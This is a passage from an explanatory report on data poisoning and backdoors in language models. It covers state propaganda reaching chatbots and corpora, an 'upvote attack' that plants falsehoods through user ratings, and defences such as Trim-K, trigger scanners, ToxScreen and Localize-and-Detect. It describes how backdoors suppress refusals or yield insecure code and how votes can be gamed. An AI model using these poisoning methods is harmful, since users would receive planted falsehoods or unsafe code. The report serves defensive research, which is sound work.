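| NewsGuard, 2025 | 450 | 15 Pravda claims, with neutral, leading and adversarial prompts | 34% repeated the claim |
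| Alyukov and colleagues, 2025 | 416 | 13 prompts, ten of them on narrow claims | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, 2026 | 3,000 | 50 claims from one sanctioned organisation | 17% served its purpose |
| NPR, 2026 | 180 | 15 recent claims, with neutral and leading prompts | About 25% failed to debunk fully |
| Global Disinformation Index, 2026 | 256 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, often with a source or warning |

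The table doesn't show whether chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026, because the claims, models and scoring all differ. In April, Blachez (2026) reported in *Mistral’s Le Chat, Europe’s Leading Artificial Intelligence Chatbot, Repeats Falsehoods* that Le Chat repeated state-sponsored falsehoods about the Iran war half the time.

### Why an answer rarely reveals where a claim came from

All these audits tested finished products, most of which could search the web, so a planted page could change an answer regardless of what the model had learned in training. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) showed this by giving models articles from one country's state media and asking about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest for media in English, which mostly addresses foreign readers.

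A link in a model's answer suggests that the claim came from a web search, but a claim without a link may still have come from a search rather than from training. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources the model had used.

The falsehood can also come from the user's question. When a user asks why the Truth Social ban happened, a model can invent a reason even if the story was in neither its training data nor its search results.

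Some answers depend on the product around the model. Policy Genome, a Ukrainian initiative, asked six models about seven Russian narratives in three languages. Channel 24's *Заставляют врать о войне* reports that the Russian assistant Alice first wrote a truthful answer about the Bucha massacre, then replaced it with a refusal. This suggests that a filter acted on the finished answer. DeepSeek-V3 supported propaganda in two of its seven Russian answers (29%) and in none of its English or Ukrainian ones. This difference could come from training data, search results or the developer's choices.

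Even blocking the suspect sites may not stop a model from repeating their claims. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude's search tool a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claims hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of 34. Other sites may have carried the same claims, or the model may have drawn on its training data. With so few answers, the test could also have missed an effect of the list.

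A better test would turn off search and ask neutral questions about claims published well before the model's training cutoff. It would also need a similar model trained without the suspect pages for comparison, since a model could make up the same false answer without having seen them. Outsiders can run this test on open models but not on the commercial ones in these audits.

### State media in training data

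Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, came closer to showing influence through training data. They searched the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, for text that closely matched state-coordinated news or articles from an official Communist Party study app. Their page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* reports that about 1.64% of the documents matched. That is roughly 41 times the share from Chinese Wikipedia.

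They then trained models further on such material and, according to Li and colleagues' summary, the models became more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China's institutions and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. Similarly, in other countries, less press freedom was associated with more favourable answers in the country's language.

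The training experiments can separate the effects of training from those of retrieval, which chatbot audits can't do. The evidence for commercial models is still indirect, because nobody outside the companies can inspect their data. In Good Authority, the researchers acknowledge that none of their six studies could prove the claim alone and that the case rests on all of them together.

This case has strong evidence for the second and third conditions in open models, but not for intent. Governments control news mainly to influence people. The study shows that they now also have a reason to publish articles to change language models, but it doesn't show that China published these articles for that purpose.

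A corpus can also become more one-sided without anyone adding text. Li and colleagues examined FineWeb, a public corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and divided state-funded and state-run outlets into editorially independent and state-controlled ones. Among English pages from these outlets, the state-controlled share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. It rose most sharply after late 2024, when many independent publishers apparently blocked AI crawlers and the number of pages from them fell several-fold.

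The rise in controlled outlets is smaller when measured as a share of the whole corpus. State media overall fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, while controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18%. State media's share is much higher in some languages, such as Uyghur, where it makes up 17.8% of pages and more than half of those come from controlled outlets.

### Campaigns that target AI crawlers

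Some propagandists have said openly that they want to influence models. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes pro-Kremlin content in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI", according to NewsGuard. His remark doesn't show that the operators of the Pravda network have the same aim. The evidence that they do is mainly that the network publishes an enormous amount for very few readers. One of its English sites had an average of 955 visitors a month. Alyukov and colleagues suggest another possible motive for such campaigns, that Kremlin operators exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

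Leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions, provide better evidence of intent. Bloomberg obtained 73 documents dated between May 2023 and April 2026. According to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's findings, one proposal for Germany called for about 200,000 web pages and at least 100 edits to articles a month. Its stated aims were to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms.

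The agency proposed an imitation of Wikipedia for Armenia, with pro-Russian articles. Bloomberg found three similar sites, created in January, which a hosting company later blocked. The documents show the agency's plans, but not that its pages reached a training set or changed a model. The word "train" may not refer to model training, since the proposal could work entirely through search.

The Pravda network has published enough text that it could plausibly influence models through their training data. If its 3.6 million articles averaged 400 tokens and a developer collected all of them, they would come to about 1.4 billion tokens, or 0.014% of a corpus of 10 trillion. Pretraining experiments have planted simple behaviours using smaller shares of the training data. But the articles cover thousands of subjects, and NewsGuard counted only 207 distinct false claims, so the share for any one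 claim would be far lower. Removing duplicates would reduce it further, because the network republishes the same items on many sites.

Developers can also exclude the Pravda network's sites by name. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a multilingual model, reports that the model's developers removed the network's domains from their training data. The network's claims could still get in through other pages that repeat or cite them. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles, which many developers include in their training data.

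The effect on chatbots so far seems small for ordinary questions. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that journalists at the German broadcaster NDR found chatbots named the network as a source in 2 of 30 queries. Those citations also reflect text retrieved at the time of the query, so the network's effect on any commercial model's weights remains unknown.

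## Tests of defences

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a commercial model has learned a planted claim, but the model's developer can inspect the data, change the training method or compare the finished model with an earlier version. Researchers have tested many such defences, mostly on small models and against attacks they built themselves. No published study appears to have tested a defence against the upvote attack.

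### Filtering data before training

The simplest defence is to choose sources carefully. A developer can block known propaganda sites, as the developers of TildeOpen did with the Pravda network, or compare downloaded files with hashes from the publisher. Blocking only works on sites that somebody has already identified. A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the publisher hashed it, but its contents may have been false from the start.

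Deduplication removes documents that are identical or nearly so, which should work against poison that repeats a few texts. It would do much less against the half a million different documents in the study of command-line agents. It usually compares whole documents, so it may keep every copy of a comment that appears under a thousand different articles.

Quality filters score each document, for example by its perplexity. Suppose a web page has 950 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20, and someone adds a comment of 50 tokens with perplexity $q$. The perplexity of the whole page is then

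$$\exp(0.95\ln 20+0.05\ln q).$$

A gibberish comment with a perplexity of 50,000 raises the page's score from 20 to about 30, while a fluent false claim with a perplexity of 25 raises it only to 20.2. A filter with a cut-off at 25 would reject the first page and keep the second. It would treat a true comment the same way as the false one, because perplexity measures how predictable the wording is and has little to do with accuracy.

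The experiments fit this calculation. An ordinary quality filter rejected all the jumbled texts from Bouaziz and colleagues, but the readable comments from Graf and colleagues passed the filters almost as often as the comments they replaced.

Anomaly detection looks for records that differ from the rest, such as answers with an odd word or labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability. It can catch false sentiment labels, but the correctly labelled poison used by Wan and colleagues contains few such anomalies. Difficult but legitimate examples also have low-probability labels, so a strict filter removes some of the most useful data.

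### Preference training that tolerates false labels

Some methods accept that false labels will get into the data and try to limit the damage. rDPO, which barely helped in *PoisonBench*, assumes that each label has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. It replaces the DPO loss $\ell(z)$ with

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Here $z$ measures how strongly the model favours the answer labelled as better, relative to the frozen copy, and $\ell(-z)$ is the loss for the opposite label. If the label errors are random, the corrections cancel them out on average, but they may not cancel errors introduced by an attacker, who does not choose labels at random.

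Yang and colleagues designed Trim-K, a version of DPO that defends against deliberate label flips. The developer has to supply $K$, an upper limit on the number of flipped labels. In a log-linear model, flipping a label changes the gradient by a constant vector, $\beta v$. Its length is the same whichever answer is labelled as better, so the developer can calculate it from poisoned data. Trim-K deletes the $K$ pairs with the longest $\beta v$ and trains on the rest. A softer variant keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

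Consider again the four pairs from the mathematical example, in which the attacker flipped A and B:

| Pair | Length of $\beta v$ | Flipped | Trim-K with $K=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.076 | No | Deletes it |
| A | 0.072 | Yes | Deletes it |
| B | 0.063 | Yes | Keeps it |
| C | 0.051 | No | Keeps it |

Trim-K removes one false label and one correct one. Pair B then makes up half of the remaining data, and its flip shifts the average gradient by 0.032. Without the defence, the two flips together shift it by only 0.021, because they partly cancel and are averaged over four pairs. Deleting half of a dataset is extreme, but trimming can also increase the shift on a larger scale.

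The guarantee covers every possible set of at most $K$ flips:

$$\lVert\nabla\tilde F(\theta)-\nabla F(\theta)\rVert\;\le\; B+\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K}$$

$F$ is the loss on the full clean dataset, and $\tilde F$ is the loss on what remains of the poisoned dataset after trimming. $N$ is the number of pairs, $\delta$ is the largest length of $\beta v$ among the pairs that Trim-K keeps, and $B$ is the error from discarding honest pairs. The final weights can differ from clean ones by at most the right-hand side divided by $\mu$, a measure of how sharply the loss curves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that $\mu$ can be small, which makes the bound loose. The guarantee no longer applies if the attacker flips more than $K$ labels.

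To test the method, they used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences and flipped 30% of the labels, which they describe as a severe stress test. They measured how far each trained model's preferences among 100 candidate answers differed from those of a model trained with DPO on clean data. Some versions penalise moving the weights away from the frozen copy.

| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips of the pairs with the largest $\beta v$ | Flips aimed at a target model |
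|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K does very well when the attacker flips the pairs with the largest $\beta v$, because it deletes exactly those pairs. Against the targeted attack it did worse than plain DPO, since it deleted only 42% of the flipped pairs. Adding the penalty to plain DPO cut the deviation from 0.289 to 0.130, and trimming reduced it only slightly further, to 0.118. WDPO, a method for preferences that differ between groups of people, did best here without deleting anything. WDPO also penalises movement away from the frozen copy in this set-up, so most of the protection seems to come from limiting how much the data can change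 the model.

However, the penalty alone moved the model 0.069 from the clean result even with no attack, which is more than the damage from flipping 30% of the labels at random. The zeros for Trim-K in the first column depend on the developer knowing that there was no attack and setting $K=0$. With $K$ at 48,000 on clean data, Trim-K deviated by 0.018 and the softer variant by 0.007.

The trade-off is worse for smaller attacks. In runs with 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, the versions with a penalty beat undefended DPO when the attacker flipped 20% or 30% of the labels. At 5%, these versions were further from the clean model than undefended DPO on every dataset. On HH-RLHF, for instance, the deviation was 0.039 with Trim-K and the penalty, and 0.015 without a defence. Most preference attacks in the literature use 5% or less.

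The choice of $K$ mattered little with the penalty in place. Under a fixed 20% attack on the Stanford data, the deviation was 0.039 when the developer assumed no flips and 0.036 when the developer assumed 32%, compared with 0.074 for plain DPO. Trimming without the penalty got worse as the assumed number of flips rose, even though the guarantee requires that number to be at least as high as the true one.

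All of these tests used a small preference model on top of frozen text features, and the guarantee does not extend to a language model whose features change in training. The tests also measured the overall deviation from a clean model. A backdoor or a single planted fact might barely affect that number, so the results don't show whether the method would stop either.

### Rewards that a program can check

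A developer can avoid preference labels where a program can mark the answers, as in the GRPO stage of the command-line agents. Sanderson and colleagues point out that nobody outside the developer then supplies preference labels, so there are none to corrupt. They mention an exception for decentralised training, in which untrusted computers generate the attempts.

Checking answers with a program works for mathematics problems with known answers and for code with tests. It doesn't work for advice, tone, political balance or most open questions of fact, where developers rely most on people's judgment. An automatic check also covers only what its author thought of. The insecure programs in the upvote experiment would pass a test of whether they fetch a web page, because they still work without the certificate check.

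Clean rewards don't necessarily remove poison from earlier stages either. Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks left the pretraining backdoor in command-line agents almost unchanged. (Clean preference tuning did suppress some fine-tuning backdoors, but this depends on the preference data being clean.)

### Looking for the trigger in a finished model

A company that downloads a model usually can't see the data it was trained on. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) proposed a scanner that works without that data. It relies on poisoned models memorising some of the poisoned text they were trained on. The scanner makes the model generate text under many settings, collects strings that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output probabilities. It then compares the model's answers with and without each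 string.

Sun and colleagues ran the released scanner on four models poisoned with a trigger phrase, using 510 generation settings for each. It detected two, with scores of 0.86 and 1.00, while none of eight clean models scored above 0.38. In the two detected models, the true trigger appeared in 288 and 316 of the 510 generated texts, and the scanner ranked it first. The scanner searches for trigger phrases, and it detected none of 18 models with the poison from *PoisonForge*, which acts on a whole task and has no trigger phrase. Fragments of the planted content did appear in the text from all 18, so the models had memorised their poison.

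A model may also produce memorised triggers too rarely for the scanner to find them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that reacts to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt was related to this trigger, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The experiment tested only the scanner's premise, with one generation setting, so the full scanner might have done better. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes the trigger is a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt, and does not extend to triggers that vary in position.

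### ToxScreen

Hughes and colleagues built ToxScreen to test whether a defender who has the model's weights and a suspicion about the planted behaviour can recover the trigger without the training data or a clean model for comparison. Its poisoned models have between 1 billion and 70 billion weights.

The most successful method was a plain search. It inserted each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 test prompts (some 3.6 million answers per model) and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behaviour appeared. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one, but found strings that make many models misbehave, whether or not those models are poisoned.

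The search had a large advantage over a real defender because the researchers had put the true trigger in the list and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. A list of single tokens would not contain a trigger phrase the defender did not know, and a list of every two-token combination of 24,000 tokens would have 576 million entries.

A token's high success rate doesn't prove that someone planted it as a trigger. In one set of tests on Llama-3.1-8B, half of the ordinary tokens produced harmful answers at least 53% of the time. In a poisoned Qwen3-4B that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking wasn't evidence that it had been planted.

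To separate triggers from strings that simply break a model's safety training, Hughes and colleagues calculate

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}.$$

The number $\sigma_1$ measures how strongly small changes to the input alter the link between the model's weights and the behaviour in question. The researchers calculate it with and without the candidate string $c$ in the prompt. The ratio of the two values was usually low for planted triggers, and a cut-off at 0.80 removed most of the misleading candidates. The researchers report no overall false-alarm rate, and they mention a cut-off of 0.70 elsewhere.

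A backdoor may also respond to words other than its planted trigger. In one model, poison that referred only to Joe Biden created a backdoor that the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated, up to 97% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that other words activated several kinds of backdoor, almost regardless of where the words appeared. This makes a backdoor easier to notice, since a defender needs to find only one of the words that activate it.

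Backdoors are easier to find than to remove. Hughes and colleagues deleted half the attention heads (components that relate tokens to one another) in models with a backdoor that suppressed refusals. The attack's success rate fell from about 21% to 10%, but the models' general knowledge scores also fell by about a quarter. A backdoor that made answers hostile was no easier to remove than the models' general abilities, and it sometimes grew stronger as the models deteriorated.

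### Localize-and-Detect

For poison without a trigger, Sun and colleagues compare the suspect model with the base model from which someone fine-tuned it. Their method, Localize-and-Detect, works in two steps:

1. It gives both models prompts from 141 writing tasks, measures how much their next-token probabilities differ, and selects the three tasks with the largest average difference.
2. It collects 90 answers per task from each model and looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers and in none of the base model's.

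Shortlisting tasks first is necessary because fine-tuning changes a model in many harmless ways. When the researchers skipped this step and searched all 141 tasks, the method flagged 21 of 30 clean models. With the shortlist, it flagged one, in which fine-tuning had made the phrase "make sure" unusually common.

In the main test, the method identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models. It caught 45 of the 53 attacks that put the planted content into at least 60% of answers, but only 11 of the 55 weaker ones. An attack that works in a third of answers could still do a lot of harm, and the method would probably miss it.

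Localize-and-Detect uses only the models' outputs, and the five most likely tokens at each position are enough for the first step. But the auditor must have access to the base model, and the list of tasks must include the poisoned one. When the researchers removed that task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. Rewording the instructions reduced the number of correct reports from 55 to 34.

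The method also works less well when the fine-tuning data is more varied. When the harmless data covered 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, the method found the poisoned task in at most two of 12 models, because harmless changes filled the shortlist. A shortlist of ten brought the number back up to eight models, but generating the answers took about three times as much computation. A commercial developer's fine-tuning data probably covers far more than 100 tasks.

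| Detector | Access needed | What the user must already know | Poisoned models found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger recovery, as tested by Sun and colleagues | Weights | Nothing specific, but the trigger must be a fixed phrase | 2 of 4 with a trigger, 0 of 18 without | No high score among 8 clean models |
| Token search in ToxScreen | Weights | The suspected behaviour and a list that contains the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases | No overall rate given |
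| Localize-and-Detect | Outputs of the suspect model and its base model | A list of tasks that contains the poisoned one | 56 of 108, including 45 of 53 strong attacks | 1 of 30 clean models |

One false alarm among 30 clean models is a low rate for an experiment but a high one for routine screening. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 models on a public site contain a strong attack. At Localize-and-Detect's rates, a scan would catch eight or nine of them but also flag about 333 clean models, so only about one alarm in 40 would be correct. The test included only 30 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be well below or above 3%. These detectors are therefore better at selecting models for closer inspection than at certifying them as clean, especially since an attacker who knows how a detector works may be able to avoid it.

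### Controls on user ratings

None of these detectors was designed for votes. A developer who trains on ratings could interrupt the upvote attack at several points:

| Control | Step it would interrupt | Existing evidence | Honest feedback at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on votes per account | Casting enough votes | Cost estimates for public rankings | Experts who rate many answers in one field |
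| Discarding votes where the prompt dictated the answer | Getting the model to write the falsehood | None for this attack | Votes on editing, translation and multiple-choice tasks |
| Requiring agreement among independent users | Turning votes into training data | Mathematical analysis of a related method | Users of rare languages, and people with unusual needs |
| Testing facts before release | Reaching other users | General knowledge tests missed the planted facts | None, since every vote still counts |

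Limiting the total number of votes per account is easy but affects honest enthusiasts as much as attackers. A limit per subject would be more precise, because an ordinary heavy user rates answers on many subjects, while the attacker needs 200 votes on one. If each account could cast at most three votes on a subject, the attacker would need 67 accounts. The developer would need a way to identify the subject of each vote and to link accounts that belong to the same person.

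Discarding votes on dictated answers would target the attack's unusual feature, which is that the user supplies the answer. In a coin-toss prompt, the user's message already contains the whole answer, so a program can search for the copied text. But the filter could also discard ordinary votes, because answers often repeat the user's words when someone asks which of two sentences reads better or has a paragraph proofread. A developer could keep such votes for teaching style and exclude the copied words from the training loss, but nobody appears to have tried this. The filter would not catch falsehoods that a model produces without being given the words.

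Requiring users to agree may provide almost no protection on an obscure subject. If three users must agree, an attacker with three accounts can satisfy the rule for an invented animal that nobody else has asked about. The rule therefore depends on whether the developer can tell that the users are independent. It would not stop sincere but harmful feedback either, because the small group of users who reward bad advice in the experiments of Williams and colleagues would agree with one another.

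Defences that discard rare complaints can put honest minorities at a large disadvantage. Suppose that 100 people see an answer, and a complaint counts only if at least three of them make it. A fault that bothers 10% of users would meet this threshold 99.8% of the time. A fault that bothers 1% of users, perhaps because it concerns their language or a rare illness, would meet it only 8% of the time, even if everyone it bothers complains. The median used by Kleine Buening and colleagues has a similar drawback, since it limits a minority's influence whether or not the minority is right. Developers could send rare complaints to a human reviewer instead of deleting them, though this would be slow and expensive.

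Testing before release avoids this loss. A general test is very unlikely to include the attacker's subject, but the developer has a record of every rated prompt and could turn the subjects with unusually concentrated votes into plain questions. Comparing the new model's answers with the old model's would then show what the votes had changed, much as Localize-and-Detect compares a model with its base. Asking the model to choose between two statements would give the earliest warning, because the votes changed those choices long before they changed its free answers. For code, existing tools can search for a missing certificate check.

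On current evidence, testing rated subjects and limiting votes per subject look like the best controls to try first, because they discard little or no honest feedback. A fair experiment would repeat the upvote attack with each control and measure both the attack's remaining effect and the number of honest votes lost.

### What official guidance asks of developers

Official guidance mostly concerns where data comes from and whether anyone has altered it. Voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, recommends that publishers of web-scale datasets provide cryptographic hashes and that developers check their downloads against them.

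In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, including those of the UK, Australia and New Zealand, advise organisations to use reliable sources, record the origin of their data, and protect it with hashes and digital signatures. They also recommend searching for anomalies and removing suspicious records before training.

The EU's binding AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, once the rules for such systems apply, to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning where appropriate (Article 15). An ordinary chatbot is not automatically high-risk under the Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately carry out adversarial testing and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not set a maximum share of poisoned training data or specify a test that models must pass.

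Records of origin and digital signatures would help against a hijacked domain or a tampered file, but would do little against a false upvote, which comes from a real account and reaches the developer unaltered.
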